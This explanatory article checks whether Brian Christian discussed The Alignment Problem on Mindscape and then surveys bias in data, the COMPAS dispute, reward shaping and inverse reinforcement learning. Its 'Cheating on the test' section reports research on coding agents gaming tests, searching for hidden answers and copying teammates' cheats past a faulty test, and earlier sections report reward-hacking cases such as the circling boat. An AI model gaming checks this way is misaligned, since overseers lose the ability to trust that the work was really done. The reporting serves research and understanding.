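# Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem and Sean Carroll's Mindscape podcast

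## Did Brian Christian discuss The Alignment Problem on Mindscape?

Brian Christian, an American writer on computing, appears never to have discussed his book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) on Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll's weekly podcast of long interviews. No episode listed from the show's launch in July 2018 to episode 375 on 23 November 2026 has him as the guest. The book is about how to make machine-learning systems do what people want. Christian talked about it at length on several other podcasts in 2021, and Carroll has discussed much of the same subject with other people.

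### The archive

Carroll is a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, according to World Science Festival's *Exploring the Deep Mysteries of Physics*, but Mindscape also covers other subjects. Recent guests include an economist, a poet and a historian of surgery. A normal episode is a conversation with one guest, and most of the autumn 2026 interviews ran between an hour and an hour and a half, according to the podcast directory Moon.fm. Carroll occasionally does an episode alone, and once a month answers questions from paying supporters for three and a half to four hours.

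Carroll told Physics Today's *Author Q&A* that some guests are people whose work he has read or whom he follows on Twitter. He said talkativeness matters a great deal, because brilliant people who give three-word answers make for bad podcasts. He usually turns down people who volunteer themselves when they have a book out, so a well-received book on a fitting subject doesn't guarantee an episode.

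Episode titles in Mindscape's *Podcast Archives* name the guest, so checking for Christian mostly means reading the list. The official pages cover episodes 1 to 91 (July 2018 to 6 April 2020), 116 to 257 (28 September 2020 to 20 November 2023) and 285 to 375 (12 August 2024 to 23 November 2026), and he is not listed as a guest in any of them. An author interview would most likely have come in the months just after the book's publication, when Mindscape's guests included Cornel West on democracy, Robert Sapolsky on behavior and Julia Galef on rationality. The episode from that period closest to Christian's subject is probably Zeynep Tufekci's on information and attention, in April 2021.

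Other pages cover most of the missing episodes. Podm8's third-party list, *Sean Carroll's Mindscape*, has episodes 259 to 274, and an older Podm8 page has 88 to 106. Mindscape's own entries cover 275 to 283, except 280, and separate entries cover 108 and 112. Episode 258 is one of Carroll's solo episodes. That leaves nine episodes: 107, 109 to 111, 113 to 115, 280 and 284. The first seven date from the summer of 2020, before the book came out, and the other two from the summer of 2024. Searches for Christian's name find no episode from those dates either.

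(A list of titles can't rule out a mention in passing, of course. Some supporter may well have asked about the book in one of those four-hour question sessions.)

Christian's name does appear in the notes to one episode. Episode 343, on 9 February 2026, featured Tom Griffiths, a Princeton professor of psychology and computer science whose new book, *The Laws of Thought*, is about the search for a mathematical theory of mind. The show notes, as reproduced in TuneIn's *Sean Carroll's Mindscape*, end with a short biography of Griffiths that names Christian as co-author of their earlier book, *Algorithms to Live By*. That mention hardly counts as an appearance on the show. Anyone who half-remembers hearing the alignment problem discussed on Mindscape may be thinking of episode 94, from April 2020, in which Carroll talked to the computer scientist Stuart Russell about making AI compatible with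 humans. Russell founded the Berkeley research center where Christian is a fellow.

### The problem in the title

Machine learning means building a system by adjusting it to fit examples or feedback, instead of writing its rules by hand. Suppose a company runs a video app (the app and the figures below are invented) and wants it to suggest things that viewers will be glad they watched. Nobody knows how to write rules for that, so the company gathers a few million records of who watched what, and for how long. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside a model, a little at a time, until the model's predictions match the records fairly well. Given a viewer and a video, the model estimates how many minutes that viewer will watch.

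The company could also let the app learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The app takes an action and receives a number as its reward, and the training program makes actions that earned higher rewards more likely. The rule that assigns the number is the reward function. Here the company picks an obvious one, a point for every minute watched.

Now take two videos. One is a twenty-minute lesson on mending a dripping tap. Viewers watch it through, mend the tap and close the app, so it earns 20 points each time. The other is eight hours of a crackling fireplace. Nine viewers in ten get bored and turn it off after five minutes. The tenth falls asleep in front of it and leaves it running until morning, which makes 480 minutes. On average the fireplace earns

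$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 480 = 52.5$$

points, more than two and a half times what the tap lesson earns. So the app comes to suggest fireplaces.

Nothing malfunctioned, and the predictive model was accurate, since the fireplace does run for 52.5 minutes on average. A better learner would have found the fireplaces sooner and might have picked out the viewers who doze off most easily. Minutes watched were only part of what the company wanted, and the viewing records don't show whether anyone was awake. The alignment problem is the general difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people want when the goal or data it is given captures only part of that.

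The show notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 098 Brian Christian* (2021) describe the problem more loosely as how to build AI that does what we want, as opposed to AI that compromises our values by accomplishing tasks that may harm us. That works as a first description, but it depends heavily on who "we" are. If advertisers pay by the minute, the company might be content with its sleeping viewers. The app would then be doing what its owner wants, and only the viewers would have reason to complain. Christian's book covers both kinds of case, and it helps to distinguish them.

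### Christian and the book

Christian's two earlier books are about what computing has to do with being a person. *The Most Human Human* (2011) grew out of a Turing test competition in which he was one of the human participants. Judges in the competition chat by text with programs and people and try to tell which is which. *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), which he wrote with Griffiths, applies methods from computer science to ordinary decisions, such as how many apartments to look at before taking one.

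The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brian Christian* lists affiliations with the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, a research group that works on the alignment problem. The *Bio / Contact* page on Christian's website describes the Berkeley post as a research fellowship. Christian therefore has a position in the field his book describes. That presumably helped him get access to researchers, and a reader might reasonably expect a sympathetic account of their work.

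W. W. Norton published *The Alignment Problem: Machine Learning and Human Values* in October 2020. The book has three parts of three chapters each, and the video app can serve as a guide to them.

The first part, "Prophecy", is about systems that predict. The main concern in its chapters, "Representation", "Fairness" and "Transparency", is what a model learns from its records and whether anyone can tell. For the app, this is the stage at which the model learns from viewing histories. A bad guess about a fireplace video does little harm, but Christian's cases include courts using predictions about people.

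The second part, "Agency", covers systems that act and get rewards. Its chapters are "Reinforcement", "Shaping" and "Curiosity", and they draw heavily on psychology, where researchers trained animals with rewards long before anyone tried it with software. The fireplace belongs in this part of the book.

The third part, "Normativity", has chapters called "Imitation", "Inference" and "Uncertainty". If nobody can write down a reward function that captures what people want, perhaps a system could learn it by copying what people do or by inferring their goals from their behavior. It could also stay unsure about the goal and so act more cautiously. An app of this sort might notice that people who wake up at seven to a crackling fire switch it off at once, and take that as evidence about what they had wanted the night before.

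The order matters to the argument. Many people who write about AI treat unfair predictions today and badly aimed goals in more powerful systems as separate subjects, with separate experts who don't always get along. Christian covers both in one book under one name. Whether they are one problem is disputable, but the fireplace example suggests they are at least similar, because in both the records and the reward, something easy to count stood in for something that wasn't.

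### Where Christian did discuss it

Christian gave at least five podcast interviews around the book. *#92 – Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) is the closest match to a Mindscape interview, with a patient host, plenty of time and a focus on ideas rather than gossip. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, published it with a transcript on 5 March 2021. The recording lasts more than two hours and thirty-nine minutes, roughly double the length of a typical Mindscape interview.

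The conversation also follows the book closely. After an introduction and about five minutes on the alignment problem as a whole, the transcript's headings are "Agency", "Shaping", "Curiosity", "Imitation", "Inference" and "Uncertainty", which nearly match the chapter titles in the book's second and third parts. A listener can read a chapter and go straight to the matching part of the conversation. Of the first five topics, curiosity and imitation get the most time, at about nineteen minutes each, while shaping gets seven. The conversation then turns to Christian's personal opinions, which a book built on reporting has less space for. No headings cover representation, fairness or transparency, the subjects of the book's first part, "Prophecy".

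Two shorter interviews came out a couple of weeks earlier, a day apart. Many Minds released *Aligning AI with our values* (2021) on 17 February. It runs for an hour and 23 minutes and comes from the Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute, which is interested in minds of all kinds, including animal and artificial ones. The episode of Brain Inspired, a podcast about neuroscience and AI, runs for just over an hour and a half. The topics listed in Brapodd's *BI 098 Brian Christian* include the history of machine learning, methods for finding out what a neural network represents internally, and inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the reward function that would explain someone's behavior. The episode is a useful supplement to the 80,000 Hours conversation because it discusses the internal workings of neural networks, the subject of the "Transparency" chapter. Someone with a background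 in brain science might even start with it.

The Closed Session, a podcast for people in the technology business, has another interview with Christian, also with a transcript. The hosts, Tom Chavez and Vivek Vaidya, had booked Christian for a keynote at their own conference a couple of months before, and they introduce Christian as an author at Berkeley who is about to leave for Oxford. They openly admire the book, so the interview probably has few hard questions.

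The interview to try for the first part of the book is "If 'All Models Are Wrong,' Why Do We Give Them So Much Power?", released on 4 June 2021 on The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast. According to CHAI's *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show* (2021), Klein and Christian discussed how governments and corporations use machine learning, how AI reflects inequality in society, what regulation of algorithms might look like, and robot ethics. Klein was not a neutral interviewer, having called the book the best on the key technical and moral questions of AI "that I've read". Christian's website credits the line to The New York Times and omits those last three words. Klein has also been a guest on Mindscape, where he talked about political polarization on episode 81 in January 2020.

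## How does a system trained on data become unfair?

A learning program picks up whatever patterns help it match its examples, and nothing in the procedure separates the patterns people want from those they would be embarrassed to repeat. This is the theme of "Prophecy", the first part of Christian's book. Sometimes the program learns a stereotype that everyone recognizes once someone points it out. In harder cases, people agree on every number in the results but disagree about whether the results show anything unfair.

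### Arithmetic with words

A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word. A program reads a large body of text and adjusts the lists until words that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers. The lists work like coordinates, with "nurse" near "doctor", and the directions between words also carry meaning. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Christian explained this in 2022 on Tech Refactored, a podcast from the University of Nebraska, and added that the same calculation starting from "doctor" gives a result close to "nurse".

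In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues measured how common such results were in a popular embedding built from Google News articles, which represents each word as 300 numbers. Their program searched for pairs of words that differ in roughly the same direction as "she" and "he", and ten American crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half the workers rated 72 of the pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and 29 (19%) stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon".

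The repair uses the same geometry. The researchers took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father" and extracted the one direction that best captured the difference. Then they removed that direction from every word that ought to be neutral. With two numbers instead of 300, suppose the first measures gender and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). The repair sets the first number to zero and stretches what remains back to its old length, which gives (0, 1). A further step puts each neutral word exactly as far from "grandmother" as from "grandfather". Afterwards the workers judged only 6% of the top pairs stereotyped, and the embedding did as well as before on a standard analogy test. (These percentages describe one embedding from the mid-2010s, and nobody should read them as a measurement of current language models.)

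Someone still has to decide which words ought to be neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues started from 218 words that are gendered by dictionary definition, had a classifier extend the list to 6,449, and treated everything else as neutral. They acknowledged that the choice was subjective. They also found associations between words that don't mention gender, such as "receptionist" being much closer to "softball" than to "football", and had no independent way to tell how much of that came from gender.

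Amazon ran into the same difficulty with a trial system for sorting résumés, Christian said on Tech Refactored. The system favored résumés that resembled those of engineers the company had already hired, most of them men, and it marked down any that contained the word "women's". It also factored in which sports applicants played and gave extra credit for verbs like "executed" and "captured", which men used more. The team tried several repairs, couldn't be confident that any had worked, and scrapped the model. Christian attributes the problem to training on old decisions, which builds in the assumption that new ones should resemble them. Had Amazon put the system to use, its rejections would have shaped the next batch of hiring records.

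### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly in deciding whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, uses two years of these scores, which reporters obtained through a public records request and matched to later criminal records. It treats a score of 5 or more as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its counts give the following results.

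| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Reoffended, among all defendants | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the tool was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

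Northpointe based its defense on the third row. A flag meant about the same risk whatever the defendant's race, so a judge who relied on it was not treating anyone worse for being black. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed the company's factual claim using the same data. ProPublica replied that things "look very different when analyzed from the perspective of the defendants", especially those wrongly classified as future criminals.

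Other critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for a flag too low, but Chouldechova found large gaps in the error rates at a higher cutoff too. Longer criminal records don't fully explain these gaps. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.72 times.

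(COMPAS was not an especially good predictor for anyone. Given two random defendants, it ranked their risk correctly about 64% of the time by ProPublica's estimate, and Northpointe's own rule of thumb put satisfactory accuracy at 70%.)

### Why both sides' numbers were right

Chouldechova showed that the two standards conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. The argument fits in one line:

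$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the score misses. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

The identity follows from counting. Correct flags make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags' share of the group by 1 − *p*, the share of people who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

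Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, so that 60% of the people it flags reoffend and it misses 40% of reoffenders. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 300 of them, and because those are 60% of its flags, it must also flag 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, or 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The score flags 180 of them and 120 of the 700 who don't reoffend, or about 17%. Someone who doesn't reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though the PPV and FNR are the same in both.

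If the first group's false positive rate is lowered to 17% and its PPV stays at 0.6, the identity implies that the score will miss about 74% of that group's reoffenders. Chouldechova did the same calculation with the Broward data and got a miss rate of around 70% for black defendants. She prefers, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ between groups, for example by setting a different cutoff for each. But a flag then means different levels of risk for black and white defendants, which gives a judge who knows this a reason to take race into account.

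The same formula shows how much of the real gap comes from base rates. The factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1.06 for black defendants in Broward County and 0.65 for white ones. Even with identical PPVs and miss rates, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. The actual ratio was 1.9, so different base rates explain much, but not quite all, of the disparity.

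*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, without using a cutoff. The result concerns three requirements. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The average score of reoffenders should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of non-reoffenders.

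A short calculation shows why that is too much to ask. Call the two averages *x* for reoffenders and *y* for non-reoffenders. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

$$p = p\,x + (1-p)\,y, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad p\,(1-x) = (1-p)\,y.$$

If *x* is less than 1, this means *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*). The right side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only other possibility is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. These results hold however the scores are produced, so a panel of human judges assigning probabilities would face the same limit.

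The theorem doesn't determine which standard should give way, and its authors declined to recommend one.

The answer probably depends on what happens to people with high scores. If a flag means detention, a mistaken one takes away an innocent person's freedom, so the first row of the table matters a great deal. Chouldechova worked through a simple case in which every flagged defendant gets the longer of two penalties. If the penalties differ by twelve months and the error rates are those from Broward, black defendants who never reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who never reoffend. If a flag leads to an offer of drug treatment instead, a mistaken one does much less harm, and missing people who need help may be the worse mistake.

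### Arrests and crimes

All of this assumes the base rates are correct, and there is some reason to doubt them. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters assembled their dataset. Correcting it lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changes the share of flagged people who reoffend, but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main complaint still holds.

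A deeper problem is that the court wants to know about crimes, but the data record arrests. Christian raised this in a CITRIS interview from around the time the book came out, *Brian Christian on the Challenges of Integrating Human Values into AI Systems*. He was talking about pretrial risk scores in general and didn't name COMPAS. The court always knows when a defendant fails to appear, but most nonviolent crime never comes to the attention of the police. A model therefore has a sound record to learn from when it predicts missed court dates, but not when it predicts nonviolent crime.

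Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 40% and 25%. A score that matches the arrest records perfectly will rate the first group as riskier, although both groups reoffend at the same rate, and checking the score against more arrest records won't reveal the error. Chouldechova gives the same warning about her own analysis, noting that in the FBI figures she used, American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

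Christian's practical advice to CITRIS starts with transparency. He says developers should publish training data where they can, and people should be able to see what a model has on record about them, since some defendants have suspected that a typo kept them in jail. Transparency would help with such errors, but it wouldn't resolve the conflict between the two standards, which arises just as much with a score that anyone could work out on paper.

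More broadly, he concludes that unfair scores and misbehaving advanced AI are related problems. He told Wiblin and Harris that making a small parole classifier do what we want and doing so for a huge language model are "kind of the same project", though about half the people he tried the idea on disagreed at first. COMPAS partly supports his view. It used arrests as a proxy for crimes, much as the video app used minutes watched as a proxy for enjoyment. But a perfect record of every crime could still show different base rates, and people would still have to choose between the two standards. A system that did exactly what its owners intended wouldn't settle that part of the dispute, because people disagree about what the system should do.

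### D'Ignazio on Mindscape

Carroll also discussed biased data with Catherine D'Ignazio, an MIT professor and co-author, with Lauren Klein, of *Data Feminism*. Their conversation, *Catherine D’Ignazio on Data, Objectivity, and Bias*, is episode 156 of Mindscape, released on 19 July 2021. They didn't discuss COMPAS, but much of what D'Ignazio said is relevant to it.

She sends her students out for fifteen minutes to record data on people's shoes, and they all come back with different categories. She argues that data are always a reduction of the world, made by someone for some purpose, and that trouble starts when people forget this. She also described a colleague who had to put on a white mask before an off-the-shelf face detection program could find her face. Without intending to exclude black women, the engineers had used the photographs that were available, mostly of celebrities and politicians,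 and had no routine for checking who was missing.

Carroll asked whether objectivity is something we have, something to strive for, or a misguided goal. D'Ignazio placed herself somewhere in the middle. She rejected the idea that everyone has their own truth, and argued for bringing in more people from more places to expose blind spots. Carroll objected that the charge of the electron is the same for everybody, and they more or less agreed that knowledge depends more on the observer's situation as it gets closer to human affairs. By that standard, an arrest rate depends heavily on the observer's situation.

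D'Ignazio's sharpest criticism was of technical work on fairness. Researchers adjust a discriminatory system, such as one for credit, until the racial bias is gone, as if history began at "T equals zero". They don't ask how lending to black Americans came to look risky, which she traces back through redlining and racial covenants to the years after the Civil War. Such researchers treat *p*, the base rate in Chouldechova's identity, as a fact of nature. Christian worries that the records may get *p* wrong. D'Ignazio would object even if the records were right, because an accurate base rate can itself be the result of past injustice.

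She wanted that history to be "part of the model", but she didn't say how to include it or what a judge should do with the defendant in court today. She still wanted to use data, and her example of using it well was Maria Salguero, who spent five years compiling news reports of women killed in Mexico because of their gender. The government wasn't keeping a count of these killings, and Salguero built the largest public database of them in the country.

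## Why do systems earn their reward without doing what was intended?

A risk score that counts arrests instead of crimes reflects any existing gap between the two. Reinforcement learning, the subject of the second part of Christian's book, can make such a gap much worse. Training searches for the behavior that earns the most reward, which may be something nobody had in mind when choosing the reward.

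When a goal is hard to measure, designers tend to pick a reward that seems to rise and fall with it. If they check the match at all, they check it against behavior they can picture, which is mostly what a sensible person would do. The training program then tries thousands of things no sensible person would attempt and reinforces whichever ones score highest. Some of these earn plenty of reward without serving the goal. If one of them outscores every way of reaching the goal, a good enough search will find it, and training will settle on it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

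### The boat that didn't finish

The standard example is CoastRunners, a computer game about boat racing. Human players see the goal as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives no points directly for progress around the course, only for hitting targets along the route. According to *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. They included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and trained a program with the score as its reward.

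The program found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. The program still scored 20 percent more, on average, than human players.

Clark and Amodei's explanation is that people often can't capture exactly what they want an agent to do, so they fall back on something imperfect that is easy to measure. They concede that this often works well. One remedy they suggest is to train a program on many similar games and let it work out a "common sense" reward, since most racing games are about finishing. They also see how that could go wrong. If driving off the road costs little in all those games, the program might treat it as a minor matter somewhere the stakes are higher. (Their other suggestions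 involve people demonstrating the task or judging the program's attempts.)

### Small rewards along the way

Some reward hacking comes from designers' attempts to help the learner. A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task may be too rare to learn from. Christian gave Wiblin and Harris the example of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In 2015 DeepMind announced a program that could learn 60 Atari games, most to a superhuman level, but it scored zero on this one. A player has to climb a ladder, cross a conveyor belt, jump a chasm, swing on a rope and dodge an enemy, among other things, before earning the first 100 points. Random button-pressing almost never gets that far, so training has no success to reinforce.

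The usual answer is reward shaping, adding small rewards along the way to speed up learning. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried it on a program that had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and reach a goal at the same time. In the first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, according to their paper as quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In Christian's version, the researchers come back after a long weekend and find the bicycle circling as fast as it can.

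Circling can earn the bicycle more points than riding to the goal. As an invented example, suppose the goal is 50 steps away and reaching it earns 100 points and ends the run. Each step nearer earns 1 point and each step away earns 0. Riding straight to the goal then earns 150 points. A loop of ten steps nearer and ten steps away earns 10 points and brings the bicycle back to where it started. After sixteen loops it has 160 points and is still 50 steps from the goal. Christian said circling was also easier to learn than riding in a straight line.

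### Taking the points back

The obvious repair is to subtract a point for each step away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general rule behind it. (Russell is the same Stuart Russell whom Carroll interviewed on episode 94.) They add a bonus of this form to the ordinary reward:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

*s* and *s′* are the states before and after a step, and *a* is the action taken. For the bicycle, a state would include its position, speed and lean. The potential function Φ, which the designer can choose freely, assigns a number to every state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks in value for each step of delay. At γ = 1, later rewards count in full. The action appears only on the left side of the equation, so the bonus depends only on where the step begins and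 ends.

For the bicycle, let Φ be minus the number of steps left to the goal, so Φ is −50 at the start and 0 at the goal. With γ = 1, a step from 50 away to 49 away earns −49 − (−50) = +1, and the step back earns −50 − (−49) = −1. The loop now earns 10 − 10 = 0. Riding straight to the goal still earns 50 points on the way and 100 on arrival.

No other loop does any better. Over a run of *n* steps, from state *s*₀ to state *s*ₙ, the bonuses in between cancel and the discounted total is

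$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If γ is less than 1, the first term fades to nothing as the run goes on, which leaves −Φ(*s*₀). That number depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did. Every way of behaving gets the same total bonus, so their order from best to worst doesn't change. (For γ = 1 the theorem also requires that every run reaches a final state sooner or later, whatever the agent does.)

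A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The theorem guarantees that a policy is optimal with the bonus if and only if it is optimal without it. Klassen points out that the same holds for nearly optimal policies, which is useful because training seldom reaches a perfect one. Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form can make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. They traced several well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses of the wrong form.

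None of this guarantees faster learning, which depends on a good choice of Φ. The ideal Φ would be the total reward an agent can expect from each state if it acts perfectly from then on, but anyone who knew that would already have solved the task. Ng and colleagues used a rough estimate of it in one test, on a grid where a move went as intended at least 80% of the time. The agent lost one point per step, so they divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and made the result negative.

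Because the theorem ensures that shaping won't change which behavior is best under the original reward, a reward that favors the wrong behavior will still favor it after shaping. Suppose OpenAI had given its boat a bonus for progress around the course and taken it back whenever the boat lost ground. Each lap of the lagoon would have earned no net bonus but still earned the points for three targets, and circling would have beaten finishing by exactly as much as before.

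DeepMind (2020) treats the boat as a case of shaping, in which the reward for hitting targets changed the optimal policy. That makes sense if the real reward was for finishing the race. But in OpenAI's account, the program trained on the game's score, so there was no correct reward for the theorem to preserve. Someone could easily have written one that gave points for crossing the finish line. DeepMind acknowledges that specifying the final outcome can itself be hard, and nobody knew how to do it for the video app, whose makers wanted viewers to be glad of what they had watched.

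### Dustpans and television

Christian described reward design to Wiblin and Harris as a "double optimisation problem". The designer looks for a reward that will produce the right behavior, while the system looks for whatever behavior gets the reward. Christian agreed with Wiblin that fixing one loophole tends to reveal another, and compared the work to whack-a-mole.

His stories about curiosity fit that description. DeepMind gave its Montezuma's Revenge program a bonus for any screen image it hadn't seen before, and the program could then play most of the game. Researchers from OpenAI and Berkeley later put a television in a maze with an agent trained on a novelty bonus. The agent stopped as soon as the screen came into view, because the television supplied new images faster than exploring did. A Berkeley group addressed this by rewarding only the kinds of novelty that the agent could control.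 Christian called the approach clever but didn't think the field had a unified solution yet.

Christian concludes from the work on shaping that rewards should be for states of the world, not the agent's actions. His friend and co-author Tom Griffiths once praised his young daughter for sweeping some dirt off the floor with a toy brush and pan. She promptly tipped the dirt back onto the floor so she could sweep it up again. Christian said Griffiths should have praised the clean floor.

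That is good advice, but it's less strict than the theorem. A child who is praised every time the floor becomes clean can still earn praise twice by dirtying the floor in between. To close the loophole, Griffiths would have to take the praise back when the dirt came out of the pan. Christian did say that the bicycle should lose points for riding away, but he noted that this is harder with people, since an organization can't exactly take back someone's salary after a mistake. He also described, and generally agreed with, a more drastic view held by Russell among others, that people should stop designing rewards by hand because they can't predict which loopholes a system will find.

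### Cheating on the test

Christian also told Wiblin and Harris about a hypothetical agent rewarded for a high score in basketball. A reasonably intelligent agent would get good at basketball, but a superintelligent one would discover that the score is only electrical current in the scoreboard and rewire it. Coding models do a modest version of this without being superintelligent.

Developers train these models partly by rewarding them when their code passes a set of tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave leading models hard problems in an environment from which the answers couldn't leak. Nearly all of them looked for the answers anyway, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix or the file system for hidden tests. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of reward hacking, at 76.1%, and Kimi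 K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. A prompt about the validity of the results lowered the rates by only about six percentage points.

Gui thinks that models pick up the habit in training environments that do leak answers. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead treats it as a structural result of giving capable models a proxy to optimize. Its evidence is that language models with no training on the task scored well on the visible reward in simple grid worlds and poorly on a hidden safety goal. This doesn't rule out Gui's explanation, because the models could have learned the habit in earlier training.

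All of these agents worked alone, as did the boat and the bicycle. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when agents can see each other's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models, registering the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it broke those rules to get its code past the faulty test.

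| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with no earlier work to see | 33% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat with the label "accepted" | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| On a new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the previous one | 70% |
| On a new problem, with no earlier work to see on either | 32% |
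| In networks of 256, with at least one cheating neighbor | 44% |
| In networks of 256, with no cheating neighbor | 2% |

The jump from 7% to 33% came from one sentence in the team instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they were also given that sentence. Team agents who weren't given it cheated in 4 of 68.

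An accepted cheat probably showed agents a method that worked, which would explain why many copied cheats even after a rejection. The "accepted" label also seems to have acted as permission. When Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code shown was identical.

The boat learned its trick over many rounds of training, from a score that carried no information about the purpose of a race. Vaid's agents had the rule in plain words and received no training during the experiments. The same model with the same settings went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating because of what was in a shared file. A developer who tests a model only on its own, as most research on reward hacking has done, could miss this effect.

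It is less clear how well these results apply to other work. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about 16,000 of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An older Claude model had the highest rate in *BAITBENCH*, so rankings of models may depend heavily on the version and the task. The cheating also didn't always persist. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate on the new problem was 39%, not far above the 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

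Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed a cheat without a label, but 82% did if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before then.

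## Can a machine learn what people value?

Designers can have a system work out a reward by watching what people do or asking which results they prefer, instead of writing the reward by hand. The third part of Christian's book, "Normativity", is about such methods. These methods depend on assumptions about people, who make mistakes, change their minds and disagree.

### From behavior to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior. Ng and Russell, two of the three people who proved the shaping theorem, published the idea in 2000.

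Suppose a woman walks ten minutes to a café every morning and pays $4 for a coffee, although the café next door charges $3. A program might infer that she likes the distant café's coffee enough to walk ten minutes and pay an extra dollar for it, but she may just like the walk. If she still takes the walk on a day when that café is closed, the second explanation becomes more likely.

Watching a person, for however long, can't fully determine her reward function. A reward function that gives zero for everything fits whatever she does, since no other action would have scored higher. And by the shaping theorem, her behavior can't reveal whether her reward function includes a bonus of the kind that leaves the best behavior unchanged.

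The method also assumes that people are good at getting what they want. A chess player who loses her queen by mistake didn't want to lose it, but a program that treats every move as the best available will infer that she did.

### A machine that doesn't know the goal

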